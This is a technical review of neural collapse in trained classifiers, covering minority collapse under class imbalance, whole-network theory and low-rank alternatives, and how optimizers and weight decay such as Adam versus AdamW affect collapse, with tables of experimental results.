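Fang and colleagues split the classes into a majority group with n_A examples per class and a minority group with n_B per class, and solved their model numerically for different ratios R = n_A/n_B. As R grew, the weight vectors of the minority classes moved closer together, and they became identical at a finite R. After this *minority collapse*, the classifier assigns all minority classes the same probability for any given input, so it cannot tell them apart even on its training images.

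No one had reported this in real networks. Fang and colleagues then trained VGG and ResNet networks on unbalanced versions of FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and the angles between minority weight vectors did shrink to zero. For a VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 with seven large and three small classes, this happened very near the predicted ratio at two strengths of weight decay. A model that explains a known pattern may have been built to fit it, so correctly predicting a new pattern is better evidence that the model captures something about real training.

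In another experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the minority classes at five or six images each and added images only to the majority classes. At R = 1,000, test performance on the minority classes got worse, although their own training data had not changed.

The original proof covered only the limit of infinite R. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact threshold for cross-entropy. The minority classes merge when

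λ > √n_B / N

where λ stands for √(λ_W λ_H) if weights and features have penalties of different strength. The reason is the same as at W = H = 0. Separating the minority classes pays only if the cross-entropy falls faster than the penalty rises, and with n_B examples per class out of N, it cannot fall faster than √n_B / N. For equal classes with one example each, this is the value 1/C at which everything shrank to zero.

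Suppose five classes have 5,000 images each, five others have 5,000/R each, and the penalty λ is 0.0005. The minority classes merge when R reaches about 30, which leaves them about 167 images each. If λ were a tenth as large, they would not merge even at R = 1,000.

Minority collapse therefore does not occur in the model when the penalty is very weak. Thrampoulidis and colleagues worked out the limit as λ goes to zero. The weights and features grow without bound, but their directions and relative lengths converge to those of the solution to a simpler problem: find the smallest ‖W‖² + ‖H‖² for which each example's correct logit exceeds all its wrong ones by at least 1. The optimal logits are 1 − 1/C for the correct class and −1/C for the others, regardless of class sizes. The resulting arrangement, which they call *simplex-encoded-labels interpolation*, or SELI, is the ordinary simplex when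 the classes are equal in size.

When classes differ in size, the logits stay symmetric, but the weights and features no longer match. The loss includes a penalty on feature length for every example in a class, but only one penalty on the length of the class's weight vector. The loss is therefore lowest when large classes have long weights and short features. The table applies their formulas to ten classes, half of them minority classes.

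| Ratio R | Weight length, majority ÷ minority | Feature length, majority ÷ minority | Angle between two minority weights | Angle between two majority weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96° | 96° |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 88° | 98° |
| 100 | 2.40 | 0.34 | 70° | 99° |
| 1,000 | 3.01 | 0.19 | 48° | 99° |

The minority angle reaches zero only as R goes to infinity, so the finite threshold Fang and colleagues observed depends on a noticeable penalty. The penalty affects only the size of the arrangement when the classes are equal, but with three or more unequal classes it also affects the shape, and no positive λ gives exactly SELI.

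Thrampoulidis and colleagues measured how close ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks came to each arrangement when trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST and FashionMNIST at imbalance ratios (R) up to 100. The networks moved towards SELI during training and ended up closer to it than to the simplex. The match with SELI was weaker at high ratios, and weaker for the features than for the classifier weights. Even with this orderly arrangement of the training data, networks could still fail on new images from the small classes. At R = 100, the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 fitted its training set but misclassified 98% of the minority test images, compared with 10% of the majority ones.

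### Squared error and too many classes

Squared error changes the optimum because adding a constant to all the logits affects the loss. With targets of 1 and 0, no bias and one example per class, the symmetry argument gives a multiple of I instead of I − J/C. The class means are then perpendicular, as Hong and Ling note in their review of earlier work. A freely adjustable bias can absorb the constant, and the solution Mixon and colleagues found with such a bias is again a simplex.

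Centering turns such class means into a simplex, so NC2 still holds. But the alignment measured for NC3 can look slightly imperfect even in a network that has reached the exact optimum. If the classifier weights stay perpendicular while the class means are centered, the cosine between the two matrices is 0.95 for ten classes.

Fang and colleagues also derive a simplex for supervised contrastive learning, but real networks match this prediction less well. In the CIFAR-100 measurements described earlier, the class means were far from forming a simplex.

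A simplex of C vectors needs C − 1 dimensions. When the feature space has fewer, the features within a class still collapse, but the classes can no longer all be equally far apart. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, analyzed gradient descent on the unconstrained features model in this case. As the penalty vanishes, under some conditions on the parameters, the classifier weights approach vectors of equal length, arranged so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. In a plane, four classes form a square, with neighbors 90 degrees apart, and ten form a regular decagon, with neighbors 36 degrees apart. Lu and Steinerberger had already proved that the features spread evenly over a sphere as the number of classes goes to infinity.

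Gao and colleagues identify this arrangement with a *Grassmannian frame* from coding theory, but the two are not always the same. They define a Grassmannian frame as one that minimizes the largest absolute cosine, so it avoids opposite vectors as well as similar ones. The square contains two pairs of opposite vectors, so it is not a Grassmannian frame. Only similar vectors are a problem for a classifier, which makes the spreading result the safer statement. It is also the relevant result for language models, where Abrahao counts 12 to 34 times as many tokens as feature dimensions.

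### Random labels

The model does not include the input images, so it predicts the same simplex whether the labels describe the images or are assigned at random. Experiments can test this prediction, though one could also take it as proof that the model leaves out everything important about learning.

Zhu and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained four-layer fully connected networks and ResNet-18s of several widths. Sufficiently large networks memorized the random labels, and their features and classifier weights collapsed in the usual way. Narrower networks made more errors on the training set and collapsed less.

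The experiment supports the assumption of free features for networks large enough to fit their training data, but the assumption breaks down in the narrow networks. It also fails in any network when two identical pictures have different labels, because the network gives them the same features while the model would assign them to different corners of the simplex. Mixon and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all inputs are distinct.

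In the network trained with random labels, a picture of a dog and a picture of a truck can end up at almost the same point because they share a label. Collapse on the training set is therefore not evidence that a network has learned what the members of a class have in common. The shape of the arrangement depends on the loss, the penalty and the number of examples per class, not on the content of the pictures.

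Mixon and colleagues remark that the model has no hope of generalizing to a test set, since it assigns features only to training examples. Zhu and colleagues compared three optimizers and found that all of them led to collapse, but the resulting networks differed clearly in test accuracy.

We also can't tell from the location of the minimum how long a real network needs to reach it, and in Rupa's runs this took very long. We need a theory of the whole network to determine whether the simplex still minimizes the loss when the earlier layers must compute the features from real inputs.

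## Theory of whole networks, and solutions that cost less than collapse

Several proofs since 2024, each for a particular kind of network, show that collapse can occur even when the features are not treated as free variables. Other work from the same period shows that when a network ends in several ordinary layers, a less symmetric arrangement of the class means can have a lower loss than the simplex. In these results, each class still shrinks to a point (NC1), but whether the class means form a simplex (NC2) depends on the architecture and the loss.

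### Networks that end in linear layers

Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) gave the first proof of neural collapse that covers the training of a whole deep network, in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*. Their network has nonlinear layers followed by at least two linear ones, and gradient descent minimizes its squared error plus weight decay.

Suppose this network already fits its training set, so that all pictures of cats get nearly the same logits. Their features can still differ, but only in directions that the last weight matrix W_L maps to zero. With 512 features and ten classes, there are at least 502 such directions. Weight decay removes this freedom through the quantity

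D = W_LᵀW_L − W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ

Without weight decay, D keeps its starting value under gradient descent with infinitely small steps (see the first section). With weight decay of strength λ, D shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Once D is near zero, the two layers are *balanced*, and W_{L−1} produces features almost only in the directions that affect the logits. Two examples with the same logits must then have nearly the same features, which is NC1.

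The balancing is slow. With λ = 0.001, reducing D a hundredfold takes t ≈ 2,300, or 2.3 million steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Stronger weight decay speeds it up, but the theorem needs a small λ because strong decay keeps the network from fitting the data. Rupa found a similar trade-off in experiments, where too little or too much weight decay prevented collapse.

Jacot and colleagues need strong assumptions to prove that gradient descent reaches a good fit in the first place. The first layer must have at least as many neurons as there are training examples (60,000 for MNIST), and widths must not increase from the second layer on. The nonlinearity must be smooth with a slope that never reaches zero, which excludes ReLU. The second layer must start with small weights and the others with large ones.

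NC2 and NC3 require a further condition. The condition number of a matrix is the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. If the matrix of class means has condition number 1, the means are perpendicular and equally long, which is optimal for squared error without a bias. Balanced linear layers all have the same singular values, so if the product of m such layers has condition number κ, each layer has condition number κ^(1/m). For κ = 100, each layer's condition number is 10 with two layers and about 1.6 with ten. Jacot and colleagues bounded κ at global minima and for solutions stable at large learning rates, but not for gradient descent in general. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding linear layers brought the class means closer to perpendicular and hardly affected NC1.

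### Small gradients instead of balanced layers

Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, showed that NC1 does not require balance. They studied a three-layer network whose first layer is infinitely wide and follows the mean-field limit, in which features can change during training. The features are an average over the neurons of the first layer,

h(x) = average of a · φ(u · x)

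where u contains the weights into a neuron and a the weights out of it. Training minimizes squared error with weight decay, and adds a little noise to the weights at each step.

By the theorem, NC1 nearly holds wherever both the loss and the gradient are small. Where the gradient is zero, the pull of weight decay on each a balances the pull of the loss. The loss depends on a only through the logits, so its pull is a combination of the classifier weights. The noise also affects a, but its effect cancels in the average over neurons. All features therefore lie in the span of the classifier weights, where only one feature vector produces a given set of logits.

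Wu and Mondelli also proved that training reaches such points. If weight decay and noise are weak enough, the within-class share of the variance falls below any chosen level and stays there, except during periods of finite total length. In a test, they grouped the MNIST digits into three classes by remainder after division by three and kept the last layer fixed, which left the layers unbalanced in all four runs. The within-class variance still fell to a low value.

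Because the theory includes the inputs, it can also address performance on new data. When a linear boundary separates each class from the others with a margin, a two-stage version of the training gives both NC1 and a test error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training examples. Collapse and good generalization can therefore occur together, though the proof does not derive one from the other.

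### Arrangements of lower rank

*Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) extends the unconstrained features model to the last L weight matrices, with ReLU between them and freely optimized features as input to the first. With enough layers and classes, the symmetric arrangement no longer minimizes the loss.

The reason is the way weight decay charges for *rank*, the number of independent directions that a matrix uses. Suppose a product of m matrices must carry one direction with strength s. The cheapest way is for each matrix to contribute s^(1/m), at a total cost of

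(λ/2) · m · s^(2/m)

For m = 2 this is λs, as in the previous section, so the penalty for a direction of strength 16 is four times that for one of strength 4. For m = 8 the ratio is only 1.4. With many layers, the total penalty depends mostly on the number of directions, because every layer must carry each of them. Using fewer, stronger directions then lowers the penalty.

A small example comes from Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, who studied the same question for cross-entropy, mainly with linear layers. Divide the classes into pairs. Each example gets a logit of a for its own class, −a for the partner class and 0 for all others. With four classes the matrix of logits is a times

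| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Logit 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

This matrix has rank 2, and both nonzero singular values are 2a. The simplex with the same a has rank 3, and its nonzero singular values are all a. The paired arrangement has the lower cross-entropy because the gap to the partner class is 2a instead of a. Whether its penalty is also lower depends on the number of layers. For K classes, the paired arrangement has K/2 nonzero singular values of 2a, and the simplex has K − 1 of a. The next table shows the paired arrangement's penalty divided by the simplex's, counting the free features as one more matrix in the product.

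| Weight matrices after the free features | 4 classes | 6 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Wherever the ratio is below 1, the paired arrangement beats the simplex on both parts of the loss. This agrees with Garrod and Keating's theorem that the simplex is not a global minimum for four or more classes with at least three matrices, or for six or more classes with two.

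The optimal rank can be lower still. Garrod and Keating proved that with many layers and sufficiently weak weight decay, at most two directions of the optimal logits remain significant. Two are enough because any number of classes can be placed at different points on a circle, where each point has a larger dot product with itself than with any other.

Squared error needs a different construction, because the target logits for K classes have rank K. Súkeník and colleagues used ReLU to restore the missing rank at the end. In their solution for ten classes, each class corresponds to one of the ten possible pairs from five points, and the middle layers have rank 5 because they record only which two points belong to the class. Each activation pattern in the last hidden layer also corresponds to one pair. Before ReLU, its value for a class is the sum of the weights of the class's two points, where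 points in the pattern's pair have weight −1 and the other three have weight +1. The sum is −2 if the two pairs are the same, 0 if they share one point, and 2 if they share none. ReLU turns the −2 into 0, which makes the ten patterns linearly independent, so the last layer can produce all the targets.

This solution has a lower loss than the collapsed one for at least ten classes with three weight matrices, and for at least six classes with four or more. Collapse remains optimal with two classes or two weight matrices. NC1 is optimal in the last layer for any number of classes and layers, because merging the examples of a class doesn't require extra directions.

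The result only seems to conflict with that of Jacot and colleagues, in whose networks additional layers improve NC2. Their added layers are linear and come after the last ReLU. To produce squared-error targets of rank K, each of these layers must preserve all K directions. With cross-entropy, low-rank logits are enough, and adding linear layers favors the paired arrangement over the simplex.

Súkeník and colleagues also found low-rank solutions in trained networks. They attached five fully connected layers to a ResNet-20 and trained the network with squared error and ordinary weight decay on all parameters. In the third added layer, the class means had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST, compared with 10 under full collapse. NC1 held in every added layer. These runs used strong weight decay (0.08 and 0.04), and on CIFAR-10 the rank fell only when the decay was high. Ordinary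 training can therefore reach low-rank solutions, though these experiments don't show that it usually does.

### Why training still often finds the simplex

When Súkeník and colleagues used weaker weight decay or wider layers, training often reached full collapse even where another solution had a lower loss. In their model with free features, wider layers therefore tended to give a higher final loss.

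Garrod and Keating explain part of this by the shape of the loss surface. For small λ, the deep linear model has collapsed solutions where the gradient is zero and the surface does not curve downwards in any direction. Gradient descent can settle there even though the loss is lower elsewhere. With only one weight matrix, the landscape theorem of Zhu and colleagues rules this out.

They also counted the dimensions of the set of weights that produces each solution. As the width grows, the ratio of the simplex's count to that of a rank-r solution rises from below 1 towards (K − 1)/r, which is 1.8 for ten classes and rank 5. Very wide networks therefore have many more ways to form the simplex. As λ goes to zero, the losses of the two kinds of solution also become almost equal, so finding the better one lowers the loss only slightly. Flatness does not favour either solution, because the curvature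 of both vanishes at the same rate.

A set of solutions with more dimensions need not attract more training runs, and low-rank solutions still appear at widths where the simplex solutions have more dimensions. Garrod and Keating regard their explanation as heuristic and suspect that the starting weights also matter. Mixon and colleagues' analysis of small starting weights would fit that suspicion, since early training in their setting amplifies the symmetric part of the weights. However, their analysis covers only one free weight matrix.

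### Residual connections

ResNets and transformers have *residual connections*, which add each block's input to its output, so the block computes x + g(x) instead of g(x). A block whose weights are all zero therefore passes its input on unchanged and adds nothing to the weight penalty. In the deep unconstrained features model with residual connections, an optimal solution copies the one-layer solution and sets the remaining weights to zero, so extra layers no longer increase the penalty for high rank.

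Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that, for whole networks, all global minima approach neural collapse as the number of blocks L grows, with either cross-entropy or squared error. The theorem assumes classes of equal size, no conflicting labels for identical inputs, normalization layers that give every feature vector the same length, and one weight matrix per block outside the attention layers. The distance from collapse shrinks roughly as 1/√L, so halving it takes four times as many blocks.

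The proof relies on the fact that many small changes require a smaller sum of squared weights than one large change. Suppose a chain of residual blocks must double a number, and each block multiplies its input by 1 + x, where x is its only weight. One block needs x = 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. Ten blocks need (1 + x)¹⁰ = 2, so x is about 0.072 and the sum is 0.05. With 100 blocks the sum is 0.005. Similarly, a very deep network can move each training example along a smooth path to any chosen position while adding almost nothing to the weight penalty. Only the loss and the penalty on the last layer then matter. These make up the unconstrained features model with features of fixed length, so the proof justifies treating the features as free.

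The conclusion is weaker for standard transformers, which have two weight matrices in each feed-forward block. The doubling example then requires (1 + x²)^L = 2, and the sum of squares is 2 for one block, 1.44 for ten and 1.39 for 100, and never falls below 1.38. For such blocks, the theorem requires that weight decay outside the last layer weaken as the network gets deeper. With constant weight decay, Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset for which the global minima do not approach collapse.

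The theorem also does not establish whether training finds a global minimum. To check this, Súkeník and colleagues trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 epochs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB, a set of movie reviews. The collapse measures improved with depth, although the results for transformers on IMDB include only runs that converged. The label assumption excludes ordinary language modeling, where the same text can continue in several ways.

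### Collapse through the average gradient outer product

The proofs so far show where collapse is optimal or where training ends, but they do not describe how successive layers bring it about. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, proposed a mechanism that depends on the data. For a predictor f, the *average gradient outer product* is the matrix

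G = average over training examples of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

The matrix G is large in input directions that change the prediction and zero in directions that don't. Multiplying the data by G therefore suppresses differences irrelevant to the labels. A linear predictor f(x) = βᵀx that fits every label y exactly has G = ββᵀ. Multiplying an example by G gives ββᵀx = βy, which depends only on the label, so a single multiplication produces complete collapse.

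Beaglehole and colleagues studied this effect in Deep Recursive Feature Machines, which build a network layer by layer without gradient descent. At each layer, the method fits a kernel predictor to the current representations, multiplies the representations by the square root of G, and passes the result through random weights and a nonlinearity. After 18 layers, the representations of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images were close to full collapse. Multiplying by the square root of G produced all of the reduction in within-class variance, while the random layers slightly increased it.

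Beaglehole and colleagues proved that, for high-dimensional data and nearly linear kernels, the distance from collapse shrinks by at least a constant factor per layer, up to a small error. They also considered optimizing the kernel together with the predictor, and proved that in a relaxed version of this problem, the only optimal kernel gives a similarity of 1 to pairs of examples from the same class and 0 to all other pairs.

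In ordinary networks the evidence is less direct. Any weight matrix W rescales the input along certain directions and then rotates the result. The rotation cannot change the ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), so only the rescaling and the nonlinearity can. In fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets trained from small starting weights, the rescaling caused most of the collapse. The matrix WᵀW, which determines the rescaling, had an average correlation of 0.74 with G in the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and in the fully connected network on MNIST. This makes G a plausible cause of NC1 in trained networks, but Beaglehole and colleagues did not change G during training to see whether collapse changed with it. NC2 progressed strongly only in the last layer, which they attribute to the preference for low rank.

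### Fixed kernels and the random regime

If collapse requires features that adapt to the data, it should be weak in the lazy regime. Kothapalli and Tirer (2024), in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, tested this for wide two-layer networks. A kernel gives the dot product of any two inputs' features, which is enough to calculate Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) without knowing the features. They showed that, for data drawn from Gaussian distributions, the features of the neural tangent kernel, which describes lazy training, are no more collapsed than those of the random network's kernel.

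They then tried a kernel that adapts to the training data. It produced more collapse than the random network's kernel and came reasonably close to trained networks when a linear boundary could separate the classes. It could fail for unequal classes and for high-dimensional data without such a boundary. Adapting to the data therefore matters, but this kernel captures only part of that adaptation.

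*Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (2023) derives collapse from a tangent kernel that has changed during training. It assumes that the kernel has larger values for pairs of examples from the same class, a pattern that appears in a ResNet-20 trained on MNIST. A random network's kernel does not depend on the labels, so it cannot have this pattern for arbitrary labels.

The proofs for whole networks also use kernel-style arguments, but only to show that training reaches a low loss. In the proofs by Jacot and colleagues and by Wu and Mondelli, the network stays within a fixed distance of its starting point until the loss is small. Collapse comes later, and in the network of Jacot and colleagues it requires a large change in the weights. If the last two hidden layers have 512 neurons each and there are ten classes, the random weight matrix between them starts with 512 independent directions. Once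 it is balanced with the final layer, it has at most ten, so weight decay must remove nearly everything that random initialization put into the other 502.

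## Training experiments on how the optimizer erases the starting point

In several of the networks in the previous section, collapse depends on weight decay removing the remains of the random initialization from the weights. Experiments can test this by changing only the optimizer. Some combinations of weights are especially useful for these tests because gradient descent alone does not change them, so any change must come from another part of the training procedure.

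### Quantities that gradient descent leaves unchanged

Adding the same vector v to every classifier weight vector adds v · h to every logit, which leaves all the probabilities as they were. Cross-entropy is therefore flat in this direction. On one example, the gradient for the weight vector of class c is

(p_c − y_c) h

where p_c is the predicted probability, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the picture of a cat in the first section, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the three gradients are −0.335h, 0.245h and 0.090h. They add up to zero because the probabilities and the labels both add up to 1. The sum of the classifier weight vectors therefore keeps its starting value, however large the steps are.

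*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this law and several others from symmetries of the loss. In a ReLU network, the squared length of each hidden neuron's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights is conserved. In a deep linear network, these differences are the diagonal entries of the conserved matrix W_l W_lᵀ − W_{l+1}ᵀ W_{l+1} from the first section.

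The laws for neurons and linear layers hold exactly only for infinitely small steps. With a learning rate of η, one step changes a neuron's difference by η² times the difference between the squared lengths of the two gradients. Weight decay has a larger effect, because it pulls all these quantities towards zero. Kunin and colleagues combined these effects into formulas and tested them on a VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Individual weights moved erratically, but the squared lengths for whole channels followed smooth curves.

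Neural collapse requires the classifier weight vectors to form a simplex, in which they sum to zero, but random initialization does not give them this sum. Suppose the entries of ten such vectors are drawn uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, a common default for d features. Their sum then has a length of about √(10/3), or 1.83. For the vectors to form a simplex, training must either shrink this sum or make the differences between the vectors so large that the sum is negligible in comparison.

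### How fast weight decay shrinks the sum

Zhao and colleagues use the length of this sum as an additional measure of collapse, which they call NC0. A small value does not prove that a network has collapsed, but a value that stays large relative to the weights rules out full collapse. The main advantage of NC0 is that, for SGD, the training recipe determines its value throughout training, so it can be predicted without knowing the data or the earlier layers.

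Without momentum, each step of SGD multiplies the sum by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of weight decay. Take a learning rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.0005 and 350 epochs of 391 steps, with tenfold cuts in the learning rate after one third and two thirds of training. The learning rates of all the steps add up to about 5,063, so the sum shrinks to

e^(−0.0005 × 5,063) ≈ 0.08

or 8% of its starting length.

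Momentum of 0.9 carries 90% of each step over into the next, so the effect of a constant gradient grows to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times its original size. Coupled decay is part of the gradient, so momentum amplifies it too. This raises the exponent from 2.5 to about 25, and the sum shrinks to a hundred-billionth of its starting length. Decoupled decay bypasses momentum, so the exponent stays at 2.5 and the sum keeps 8% of its starting length.

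### Six optimizers compared

Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet9 and a VGG9 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They used six optimizers, each with three learning rates, six momentum values and six strengths of weight decay. They analyzed only the runs that reached 99% training accuracy, about 2,500 of the 3,888.

The experiments used SGD, Adam and Signum, each with coupled and with decoupled weight decay (marked by a final W in the name). Signum moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of the averaged gradient. The table gives the results for a ResNet9 trained on FashionMNIST with the 2020 recipe. The sum started at a length of about 1.75, close to the 1.83 expected for random weights. The other columns give the change since initialization.

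| Optimizer | Final length of the sum (NC0) | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0002 | −99.3% | −63.0% | −75.1% |
| SGDW | 0.55 | −96.3% | −42.4% | −43.5% |
| Adam | 0.34 | −99.5% | −63.9% | −79.5% |
| AdamW | 5.33 | −97.2% | −32.4% | −45.2% |
| Signum | 0.78 | −98.1% | −36.8% | −59.0% |
| SignumW | 3,186 | −95.7% | +44.2% | −1.2% |

The SGDW row agrees closely with the calculation. If the run used the 2020 study's learning rate of 0.0679 and a decay of 0.0005, the sum should fall by 69% over 200 epochs, and it fell by 68.9%. For SGD with momentum of 0.9, the same calculation gives a final length of about 0.00001, which is less than the measured 0.0002. Rounding errors probably explain the difference, because runs with much stronger decay also stopped between 0.00002 and 0.0002 when they should have ended at practically zero.

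SGDW is almost as far from collapse as AdamW in this table because its decay was too weak. With a decay of 0.05, a hundred times the value in the table, SGDW reached an NC3 of 0.10, lower than the best run of any other optimizer. Decoupling therefore does not prevent collapse with SGD, but it does require a larger decay.

The AdamW row has the same problem. With a decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of at most 0.01, decoupled decay alone would leave at least 84% of any weight's initial value after 200 epochs. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same network for 2,000 epochs with SGD and no weight decay, NC1, NC2 and NC3 ended at about 0.2, 0.55 and 0.7, very close to the values for AdamW.

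A fair test of AdamW therefore needs much stronger decay, and Zhao and colleagues tried strengths of up to 10. The lowest NC3 was still 0.49, reached with a decay of 5, and the sum in that run had grown to 8.09, so weak decay cannot explain this result.

### Why the sum grows under AdamW

After Adam divides each gradient entry by its typical size, the entries no longer add up to zero over the classes. In the extreme case, only the signs remain. The gradients −0.335h, 0.245h and 0.090h then become −1, 1 and 1 wherever h is positive, which add up to 1. With ten classes, one −1 and nine 1s add up to 8, so every step pushes the sum of the weights over the classes in the same direction.

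Decoupled decay pulls the sum back in proportion to its size. For K classes, the two forces balance when each entry of the sum has a size of

(K − 2)/λ

For ten classes, this limit is 1.6 at a decay of 5 and 16,000 at a decay of 0.0005. It is the nonzero value in the proof for the sign-only optimizer mentioned earlier. The proof assumes that the features already form a simplex and that training changes only the classifier weights, which start at zero. With two classes the limit is zero, so the obstacle appears only with three or more classes.

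Coupled decay removes the obstacle because the optimizer takes the sign of the gradient and the decay term together. It can settle only where the two cancel for every weight. Since the gradients add up to zero over the classes, the decay terms must do so too, and the sum is zero. Zhao and colleagues proved that the sum can reach this point if the learning rate falls towards zero in a suitable way. With a fixed learning rate, the weights keep jumping back and forth around the balance. (A summary table in their paper lists the outcomes for coupled and decoupled decay the wrong way round, but the theorems and proofs are clear.)

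In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues moved gradually from AdamW to Adam. They trained a ResNet9 on MNIST with a total weight decay of 0.0005 and varied how much of it was coupled. As the coupled share grew, NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed.

This shows that how decay is applied matters, but it doesn't separate the form of decay from its effective strength. For a weight of 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.001, decoupled decay of 0.0005 shrinks the weight by 0.00005% per step. Adam normalizes coupled decay along with the loss gradient, so once the loss gradient is much smaller than the decay term, each step is about as large as the learning rate, or 2% of the weight. Coupled decay can therefore be thousands of times stronger at the same setting.

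### Whether AdamW prevents collapse

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, AdamW reduced NC1 by 97% even with weak weight decay, and its best run partially collapsed, with only NC3 clearly failing. They nevertheless conclude that AdamW does not lead to neural collapse.

Some or all of that failure could come from the sum of the classifier weights. NC3 compares centered class means with uncentered classifier weights, so a vector shared by all the classifier weights makes the match look worse. For example, if the weights matched the class means perfectly once their average was subtracted, but that average accounted for 23% of their total squared length, NC3 would be 0.49, the value in the best AdamW run. The shared vector has no effect on the predictions, so a network trained with AdamW could have collapsed in every respect that affects its output and still fail NC3. Centering the classifier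 weights before computing NC3 would show how much misalignment remains.

Zhao and colleagues extended AdamW runs to 2,000 epochs, but the extra training did not close the gap. NC1 and NC2 improved in some cases, while NC0 and NC3 barely changed. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet also showed weaker collapse with AdamW than with Adam. The difference between the optimizers was less clear in small vision transformers, where NC3 fell and then rose as weight decay increased under both.

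The argument about the sum also depends on cross-entropy, because under squared error the gradient itself opposes a drifting sum. Rupa trained a small vision transformer on MNIST with AdamW and the switch to squared error described earlier. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance fell to about 0.02, and the cosines between class means deviated from their simplex values by about 0.05 on average.

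### Collapse without weight decay

Mixon and colleagues found that training with squared error can reach collapse without a penalty. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* that the same is possible with cross-entropy. Both used the unconstrained features model. With cross-entropy and no penalty, the weights and features grow forever, so they never reach a final arrangement, but their directions can still converge.

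Once the total loss is low enough that every example is classified correctly, gradient descent with infinitely small steps moves towards directions that separate the classes by a wide margin relative to total size. Among all arrangements of a given total size, the simplex has the lowest loss. Ji and colleagues proved that from any other arrangement, some small change of direction at constant size lowers the loss.

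The paired arrangement of four classes from the previous section shows why that result is needed. If the weights start exactly in this pattern, the gradient points along them, so training makes them longer without changing the pattern. After a slight disturbance, training can reach a lower loss. Ji and colleagues note that training with infinitely small steps can get stuck at such points, and that guaranteeing escape requires randomness, such as the noise in SGD.

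The sum of the classifier weight vectors keeps its starting length, but as the weights grow, its length relative to them tends to zero. NC0 as an absolute length does not show this, and only the relative length can rule out collapse. Zhao and colleagues also computed a relative length, which led to the same conclusions as the absolute one in runs with weight decay. In runs without weight decay, more momentum gave a smaller relative length but larger NC1 to NC3, so the relative length was a poor indicator of collapse.

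The weights outgrow their starting point very slowly. In a simulation by Ji and colleagues with five classes and 100,000 steps, the measures of collapse fell roughly as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving a measure at this rate requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. Ji and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks without weight decay on four image datasets. The measures of collapse generally fell, although in some runs the differences in length between classifier weight vectors stayed small and roughly constant.

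This fits the 2,000-epoch runs that Zhao and colleagues trained without weight decay. Those networks classified all their training images correctly after 40 epochs, but after 2,000 epochs their NC1 was still about ten times that of the best SGD run with decay after 200 epochs. Weight decay is therefore not necessary for collapse in principle, but it makes a large difference within a practical training time. Simon and colleagues describe the limit of very weak decay and unlimited training, in which the network first fits the data and then reaches the smallest weights that preserve the fit.

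A network can also start with almost nothing for the optimizer to erase. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks for Orthogonally Separable Data* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) studies a two-layer ReLU network whose starting weights are very small, with each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors equal in length. The conserved difference for each neuron therefore starts at zero and stays there without weight decay.

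Their proof covers the actual inputs, but it requires very orderly data, in which any two examples of the same class have a positive dot product and any two from different classes have a negative one. While the weights are still tiny, they turn towards the examples of particular classes, which makes the features of different classes perpendicular. Later, as the weights grow, the features of each class line up along a single direction. They can still differ in length, so each class becomes a single point (NC1) only if all features are scaled to equal length. The class means are perpendicular because ReLU features cannot be negative, and centering turns their directions into a simplex. Min and colleagues needed the equal starting lengths only for the proof, not in their experiments.

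### Depth, width and the length of the features

The optimizer also removes differences in scale that the experimenter adds on purpose. Rupa trained five-layer fully connected networks on MNIST with cross-entropy for 200 epochs, then multiplied the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3, 1 or 3 and continued training with squared error. The table gives averages over three seeds. A network counts as collapsed when Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) is below 0.01.

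| Factor | Average feature length after rescaling | Epoch of collapse | Average feature length at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.9 | 317 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 287 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 48.7 | 317 | 1.05 |

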